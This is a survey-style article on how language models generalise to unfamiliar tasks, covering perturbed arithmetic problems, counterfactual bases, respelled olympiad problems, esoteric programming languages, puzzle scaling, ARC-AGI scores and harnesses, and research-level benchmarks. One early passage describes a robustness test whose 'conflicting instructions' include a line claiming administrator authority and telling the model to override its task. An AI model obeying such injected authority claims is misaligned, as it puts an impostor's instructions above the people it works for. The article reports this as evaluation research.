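Most of these studies make one kind of change at one strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) alters the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at up to five strengths. Six of the seven preserve the answer. A language model generated 5,673 new texts, and automatic checks, including judgements by language models, accepted 4,473 of them.

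The table shows accuracy on the six kinds, weighted towards problems whose text changed more. Golsefid describes o4-mini as a reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its answers directly, and the other two wrote out their steps.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
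| Spelling errors and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Longer, inessential context | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Irrelevant sentences seriously affected only GPT-4o-mini. The smaller Phi-4-mini did no worse with them than without them, so the weakness does not simply follow from size or general ability. A language model had already filtered out sentences that seemed relevant, as in the replication of GSM-NoOp, so the same doubt about selection applies.

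Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score. They ranged from a mild hint to use a different operation to a line that claimed an administrator's authority and told the model to override the task. The test counts following such a line as a failure, but that failure has more to do with whose instructions the model obeys than with arithmetic.

The seventh kind of change makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the fault. All four models did this for 92% to 95% of problems that lacked an essential fact. For problems with an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini did so 47% of the time, while o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number.

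The prompt required a final number in a fixed format, which may have encouraged the models to give one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models still noticed missing facts under the same prompt. A greater concern is that GPT-4o-mini judged all the responses to unanswerable problems, including its own, and Golsefid did not check its judgements against human ones.

### Which changes still matter

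Changing the names and numbers in grade-school problems no longer has a measurable effect on models at the level of GPT-4o or above. Small open models from 2023 and 2024 lose accuracy, typically around 5 points, partly because the new numbers are larger. Adding irrelevant facts still causes errors when a reasonable person might think the facts matter. When the facts clearly didn't matter, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had a large loss of accuracy in the 2026 tests.

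Problems with impossible premises are the most promising place to look for remaining failures, since o4-mini did no better on them than GPT-4o-mini. Many models that scored well on standard benchmarks did worse on problems with extra steps and on the Alice problem, but those studies tested no models newer than 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 is the newest model that answered questions in any of these experiments, and it did so only in the informal replication. Grade-school arithmetic may be too easy to expose weaknesses in current models, because its methods are so common in their training data that new numbers hardly make a problem unfamiliar.

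## Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules, symbols or lengths

Beyond changing the names and numbers in a problem, researchers can change the rules of arithmetic, the symbols that express the problem, or the number of steps, while keeping the method of solution the same. A stored answer no longer helps, but a model that has learned the method should still be able to use it.

Accuracy can drop after such a change for at least three reasons. The model may have no method that works outside the familiar version. It may have a method but too little practice with the new notation to apply it accurately. Or it may get each step right nearly every time but still make a mistake somewhere in a long series. Each of these lowers the score, so further tests are needed to tell them apart.

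| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No transferable method | Explain the method in the prompt | Accuracy rises |
| Too little practice with the notation | Compare equally hard notations, one common and one rare, or supply ready-made parts in the rare one | Accuracy is higher in the common notation, or rises with the parts |
| Unreliable long execution | Ask for single steps from given positions | Single steps are nearly always right, but long runs fail |

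### Adding in base nine

The best-known tests with changed rules come from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). It had 11 tasks, each in a usual and a counterfactual version, and *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) lists the models as GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The survey writes a task as a function f with a subscript w for the rules that apply. The same input then has different right answers under different rules:

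$$f_{\text{base ten}}(27+62) = 89, \qquad f_{\text{base nine}}(27+62) = 100 .$$

Base nine uses the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In the base-nine sum 27 + 62, the last digits add up to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also adds up to nine, which gives another 0 and another carry, so the answer is 100. In base ten, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81, which is nine times nine and confirms the answer. The familiar answer, 89, is not a valid base-nine number because it contains the digit 9.

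The models did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, whether or not they wrote a chain of thought, but in most cases they still did better than chance. The researchers also asked control questions to check whether a model had understood the changed rule. For base nine, a control question could be which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually did well on the controls, and the other models did so in some settings, so misunderstanding the instructions cannot explain most of GPT-4's drop.

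The controls do not rule out a lack of practice. Someone who learned base 9 this morning would know what comes after 18 but would still make mistakes in long sums. Comparing several bases would be more informative. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a test set with sums in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Bases 8 and 9 require the same work by hand, but programmers use base 8 and almost nobody uses base 9. If a model does much better in base 8, it probably has a method for changing base but lacks practice in base 9.

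More recently, *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, both trained with reinforcement learning, on problems with rules that contradict ordinary knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The larger model did better on both kinds of problem, but each kept about 55% of its original accuracy. The paper concludes that the models recite existing knowledge instead of applying the new premise. That is plausible, but a lack of practice would by itself explain the drop just as well. The gap therefore remained in 2025, at least for small models, but these results don't show whether it persists in the leading models of 2025 and 2026, which are far larger.

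### Respelled languages

In a typical linguistics olympiad problem, school students get some words or sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out the rules and translate more. A language model may have been trained on the language already, and so could answer without working out the rules. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, respelled 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad to make the languages unrecognisable while keeping the logic.

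The respelling has to preserve any pattern that the solution depends on. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u, with two more forms for the other vowels, so *ev* (house) becomes *evsiz* (homeless). Swapping e with o and i with u turns *evsiz* into *ovsuz*, and the suffix still matches the vowel before it. Changing e alone would destroy the pattern. Experts listed the permitted swaps for each problem, and the researchers used them to generate up to six respellings. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and found that the same steps still solved every problem in it.

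The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. The top score on the respelled ones was 48%, by GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the respelled problems with thinking on and 30% with it off, so thinking had a clear benefit here, unlike in some of the riddle experiments.

Strange spelling might make a problem harder for people as well as models. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a respelled problem, chosen at random from six easy ones. People scored 5.7 points lower on the respelled versions. On the same six problems, the models lost 8.6 points on average, but the reasoning models lost only 5.8, about the same as people. This similarity may not hold for harder problems. Over the whole benchmark, the best score fell by about 11 points.

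Much of the remaining gap seems to come from an advantage on the originals. Three findings point this way:

- The losses were largest for some widely spoken languages, at 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one. At the two hardest levels, the loss grew with the number of speakers.
- GPT-4o could answer 8% of the original questions after the researchers removed the information needed to solve them, but only 2% of the respelled ones. It had simply translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, for example.
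- The drop was similar on five problems that the olympiad had not yet published, so the models were not just recalling published answers.

If a model knows Finnish, a high score on the Finnish problem is weak evidence that it can infer rules. The 11-point gap is therefore mostly a correction to the original scores, and the respelled score is the better measure of inference. GPT-5's respelled score ranged from 81% at the easiest level to below 31% at the hardest.

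Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score, which uses the model's worst result across all versions of each question. GPT-5's score falls to 29% on this measure. Some of that fall would happen to any model that makes occasional mistakes. If a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of seven versions of a single-answer question, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all seven right only 48% of the time.

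Unusual spellings could also lower scores by splitting words into unhelpful tokens. The researchers tested this on Aya-23-35B, an open multilingual model, by putting a dash between all the letters. Its score on the originals fell from 8.7% to 5.1%, while its score on the respelled problems fell only from 5.0% to 4.5%. The dashes removed most of the gap by lowering the score on the originals, which suggests that the model had benefited from recognising whole words, though scores this low are weak evidence.

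Adding experts' solution steps for two problems to the prompt raised four models' average score on the respelled versions from 66% to 76%. Two problems are very few, but the increase suggests that finding the rules was part of the difficulty.

A cipher goes further than respelling because it can encode meaningless text. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded nonsense words, which is slight evidence that its method works without familiar content.

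### Programs in rarely used languages

*EsoLang-Bench* applies the idea to programming with 80 problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed only one problem per language. The models then had to solve the same problems in five esoteric languages.

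No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, and every problem solved was in the easiest of four tiers. The prompt included full documentation of the language. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The 11.2% came from a condition in which the model could also see the results of running its program and revise it up to five times.

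Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them edit files and run programs any number of times. An agent could submit up to three answers per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table shows how much the results changed for GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting.

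| Language | What a program consists of | Public repositories on GitHub | Best score without tools | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that operate on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | Symbols on a grid, read in four directions | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
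| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Python has almost 685,000 repositories by the same count. *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the low scores to this scarcity, and the types of error models made without tools seem consistent with that explanation. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two languages where models did best, GPT-5.4's programs often ran but gave the wrong output. In the other three, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. The paper acknowledges that it has not proved scarcity is the cause, which would require controlling how much of an artificial language a model saw in training.

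The agents' scores make scarce training data a less convincing explanation for the failures. No model could write Whitespace without tools, but it was one of the easiest languages for agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved 81% of the Whitespace problems as an agent but only 5% of the Brainfuck problems, although Brainfuck has sixteen times as many repositories. Without tools, models kept adding visible characters to their Whitespace programs, even when told not to. An agent can write a program to a file, then run and revise it until it works, so much of the earlier failure may have come from having to write the program directly in a reply.

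Tools did not help every model this much. Across the four languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3% and Kimi K2.5 only 11.3%, although their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, differ by less than 7 points. In an earlier test reported on the EsoLang-Bench website, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 13.8% on Brainfuck, about twice what prompting alone achieved. Within months, other agents with tools had exceeded that score.

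### Why the strongest agents wrote Python

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often used metaprogramming, writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code instead of writing the Brainfuck by hand. Brainfuck has no named variables, so a programmer has to remember what each memory cell contains and where the pointer is. In Python, each cell can have a name and a function can generate the symbols for a common operation. On the problem of adding two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test.

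When Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python, so the benefit came from having some familiar language. Without tools, GPT-5.4 had solved 5 of the 80 problems. Running and correcting its own programs therefore seems to explain the rise from 5 to 29, and the generators the rise from 29 to 79, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

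These agents arguably avoided part of the unfamiliar task by converting it into a familiar one, and a model that could only write Python would have learned nothing about Brainfuck. But the generators had to produce correct Brainfuck, which requires an accurate model of how each symbol works. GPT-5.4 also solved 29 problems by hand, many more than it could have solved without a method.

Weaker agents could fail because they don't think of generators or because they can't build them. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them written advice based mainly on Opus's sessions, and then also a library of Python parts, such as functions for arithmetic and for printing numbers. The library contained no solved problems. The results are numbers of problems solved out of 80:

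| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and library | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Knowing the strategy helped very little without the library of components. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini, the obstacle was evidently building reliable components in an unfamiliar notation. Haiku failed even with the library, so it may also have been unable to combine the components. However, the library supplies much of the solution, so its effect doesn't show that Sonnet or GPT-5.4 mini could have learned Brainfuck unaided.

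### Four puzzles of adjustable size

A puzzle can also become unfamiliar by getting longer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used puzzles because results on competition mathematics were hard to interpret. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, so the older problems may have been in the models' training data. Puzzles of adjustable size avoid this problem, and a program can check every move.

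| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, with no actor near another's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
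| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. They took 25 samples at each size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens.

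On the smallest puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds of model scored close to zero. The thinking models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near that size they started writing shorter ones, although most had plenty of their token allowance left.

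In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They take this as evidence that the models have limited ability to follow logical steps, and conclude more broadly that such models fail to develop generalisable problem-solving abilities.

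The experiment supports the narrower claim better than the broader one. Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models very probably knew its algorithm already, and supplying it would then make no difference. If so, the models failed to carry out the procedure, and the result counts against the idea that they had no method.

### Small errors over many moves

Mistakes accumulate over the moves of a puzzle as they do over the steps of a chain of thought. Ten discs need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect run is

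$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36 .$$

The next table gives the same calculation for other sizes and accuracies.

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) | 12 discs (4,095 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would succeed 81% of the time with one more disc, then 66%, 43%, 18% and 3%. On a graph of success against the number of discs, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model's reliability at each move has not changed. The calculation slightly underestimates success, because Shojaee and colleagues accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, so a model could waste a move and still succeed.

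However, a constant error rate does not fit all of their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five discs. Assuming a 95% success rate, its error rate was about 0.17% per move, so its first mistake in a failed ten-disc run should typically come several hundred moves in. But it came after a little over 100 moves, and with twelve discs it came before move 50. The model therefore seems to have become more likely to make a mistake on each move as the puzzle grew. Accuracy also fell faster than a constant error rate predicts in Liang and colleagues' experiment with lists of operations.

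Failures on River Crossing are even harder to explain by accumulated errors. The same model failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves, and its moves were valid only up to about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had little practice with them. Tower of Hanoi also has a mechanical rule for the next move, while River Crossing requires some search, and a legal move may not lead towards a solution.

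### Objections to the Apple study

Critics have argued that the study's design caused some of the failures, for example by limiting output to 64,000 tokens. If a written move takes about ten tokens, the solution takes about 10,000 tokens for ten discs, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. Any model would run out of tokens at thirteen discs, or at twelve if it drafted the moves before copying them into its answer, so a score of zero at those sizes doesn't measure its ability to reason.

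But the models began to fail at eight discs, where the list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens, and they mostly stopped well short of the limit. A model may cut its answer short because it predicts that the full list will be too long. That would fit the shorter chains of thought on large puzzles, but it would not explain an illegal move before move 50.

Another objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat with two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for more. With three seats, six or more pairs cannot cross, for the following reason:

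1. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.
2. At most three agents can cross at once. With six pairs, the first crossing that puts agents on both banks therefore leaves at least three complete pairs on the near bank.
3. Someone has to bring the boat back. Unless all the agents return, which undoes the progress, it has to be a complete pair, so there are now at least four pairs on the near bank.
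4. Three seats hold only one complete pair, so the next crossing leaves at least three pairs again. The only alternative is for all the remaining agents to cross together, and there are at least four of them.

The last two steps repeat forever. With five pairs, the numbers are one lower, and the last three agents can cross together. Marking a model wrong on six pairs is a mistake, and it invalidates any scores at those sizes. The failure with three pairs still counts, because that puzzle has a solution.

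The remaining objection is that the models should have been free to write code. A program of a few lines can list the moves for any number of discs, and a model that writes it shows that it knows the method. This is weak evidence of generalisation, though, because the program is in many textbooks. The agents that wrote generators for Brainfuck are better evidence that code can help a model with unfamiliar tasks. Allowing code makes sense if the goal is to solve the puzzle, but there is reason to forbid it when studying how reliably a model can follow a procedure by itself.

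A more direct experiment would test single moves. Tower of Hanoi can be solved by alternating between moving the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. One could show a model any position from this solution, say whether the smallest disc moves next and in which direction it travels, and ask only for the next move. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, its failures on long runs come from occasional errors that accumulate. If it does worse on positions with more discs, it has trouble with the larger puzzle. Presenting the same position with and without several hundred earlier moves would show whether longer text makes the model less reliable.

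## Benchmarks made of new tasks, and how scores on them have risen

Base-nine addition and Brainfuck programs are unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks. Some researchers have tried to write tasks with no familiar version, so that a model must learn what to do from the task itself. The best known are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which grew out of an argument about what a test of intelligence should measure.

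### Learning a skill and having one

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill instead of how well it performs a practised one. A developer can raise performance on almost any fixed task by supplying more training data. A program that has played millions of games of chess against itself may beat a person who has played a few hundred, but the result doesn't show which would learn an unfamiliar game sooner.

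His definition depends on four things. The scope is the range of tasks in question. Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples leave open. Leaving out some weights, each task in the scope contributes

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

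to the system's intelligence. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice counts as more intelligent.

Nobody can calculate this ratio exactly because Chollet defines its quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general procedure can find. A test designer can still keep the denominator small by writing tasks that need only very basic knowledge and giving few examples of each.

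*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. The second worry matters more for out-of-distribution generalisation, because a developer can train a model on a class of puzzle.

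### Finding a rule from a few grids

Chollet published the first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each task has a handful of example pairs, an input grid and an output grid, and one rule turns every input into its output. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a language model usually receives them as arrays of digits. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. Here is an invented task of this kind:

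1. In the first pair, the input has two blue outlines on a black background. The output is the same except that both outlines have a red interior. The obvious guess is that the rule fills every outline.
2. In the second pair, one of three outlines has a gap in it, and its interior stays black. The first guess was wrong, and the rule seems to fill only closed outlines.
3. The third pair has closed outlines of other shapes and sizes, all with red interiors in the output, so shape and size don't matter.
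4. The test input has five outlines, two of them with gaps. The solver fills the other three and writes out the whole grid. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks take more steps to solve. In a harder version of the invented task, a key in the corner of the grid might give a different fill colour for each number of sides, so the solver would have to interpret the key before applying the rule. People take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the benchmarks and annual competitions on them.

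### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with 135 small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, describes it as the first major change of format since 2019. At every turn the player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. At launch, the model's prompt contained little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

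Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine these with new ones. One game, tu93, is a maze, and its later levels add guards and then moving patrols. In the first level, a player may learn only that a certain key moves a certain square. Later, the player has to notice when something else starts to move by itself.

The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could play two games and was no more than half as long as two separate programs for them, the games were probably too similar. Attempts to measure novelty instead of assuming it are rare, but this one compares the games only with each other, not with any model's training data.

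Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

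That 48% is not a share of games won, because the score depends on how many actions a player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level (roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it) and a is the number the model took, the level score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap that allows a little extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. A model that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores only 25%.

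This rule counts only moves in the game, not thinking. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This removes at most 4% of the level's score, which is small but may not be negligible, given that the best models were scoring below 1%.

### Scores from 2020 to September 2026

The table puts the early competition results from *ARC-AGI-3* beside later scores for general models. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the 55 unpublished "semi-private" games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness. The Claude Opus 5 scores are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

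| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner, a program search | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition result | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best verified score | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner, a 4-billion-parameter model | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
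| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Best verified score | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Between March and July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for just over a year, and ARC-AGI-3 for a few months. The competition entries ran on private tasks with limited computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models.

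The first ARC-AGI-3 scores are also less exact than they look. At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. By April the foundation had switched to a more typical player as the baseline, and its revised table listed Opus 4.6 at 0.50% and Gemini at 0.40%.

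The prompt also changed. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the new version explicitly invited models to write notes for the next turn. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, because this would have cost about $40,000. Some of them might have scored higher with the new prompt, but Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with it.

Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while a human tester received about $13 a game and a $5 bonus for winning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on all three benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet's ratio does not include money, but an organisation that wants to use a model on new tasks must also consider cost.

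### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra on the same day with a second harness, the software around a model that controls its memory and inputs. Nearly all of the difference between the two results concerns memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
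|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It carries forward any notes a model writes in its visible replies, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record gets too long, replaces older parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

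OpenAI had described the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced its output to a sixth of the original amount.

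The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. On the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no hidden reasoning as with a little. A model that has no hidden reasoning may put more of its working into its visible replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not explain the reversal, so this is only a guess.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which tests agents on ARC-AGI-3 and two other benchmarks, treats any change to what an agent sees or can do as a different environment, even if the underlying game is the same. On that view, Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% are results on two different tests. Comparisons over time need the standard harness, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, had compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

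But 99.9% may be the better measure of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games. The adapter contains no information about them, and people also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The standard harness also tests how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise. Astra had invented a shorthand in which, for example, "retract10 to2" was one step in a plan. Some of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% may therefore reflect better notes rather than better learning, and nobody has published Sol's score on the semi-private games with its reasoning kept.

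Before launch, researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concludes that strategies people devised for games they had seen did not transfer to unseen ones. This example covers only two games.

### Problems from research

Games with hidden rules are artificial. Research problems are also new, at least in the sense that nobody has published the answers, and solving them has obvious value. But when a model fails on one, it is much harder to tell whether the cause is unfamiliarity or difficulty.

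The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% (which OpenAI rounds to 98%) on a corrected set of 43. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all the FrontierMath tiers. Even a perfect solver loses points if the answer key is wrong, but corrections alone could hardly account for a rise of more than 90 points.

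Published scores for the same model on such tests can also change. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's launch page for Astra first listed a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then at 78%, and finally at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the software and the run.

Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, AI systems solved two of them, far below the 97.6% score on Tier 4. Some gap is to be expected, because every Tier 4 problem had already been solved by a person, while people have tried the Erdős problems without success. A model could therefore be very good at unfamiliar problems and still fail most of this set.

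In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have to check those. A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so people still have to confirm that it matches the claim in the manuscript. They also have to confirm that the result is new. If the results hold up, it will be hard to argue that the model only repeats known solutions. However, we can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

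Research results outside mathematics can rarely be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers can't establish a general rate of failure, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question they have studied. Still, the agents could not have copied answers from the papers, which were unpublished, and the judges knew the questions well.

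These results fit a pattern that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, in which reasoning models do well when they know enough about a field and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics problems with definite answers meet both conditions, while open-ended research questions in machine learning meet only the first. On those research questions, models may fail more because they misjudge which results are worth having than because the questions are unfamiliar.

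### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

An old benchmark can stop measuring what its designers intended even if nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python repair tasks, and a repair counts as successful if it passes the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Epoch rated it "Flawed" in September.

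The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that some of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark).

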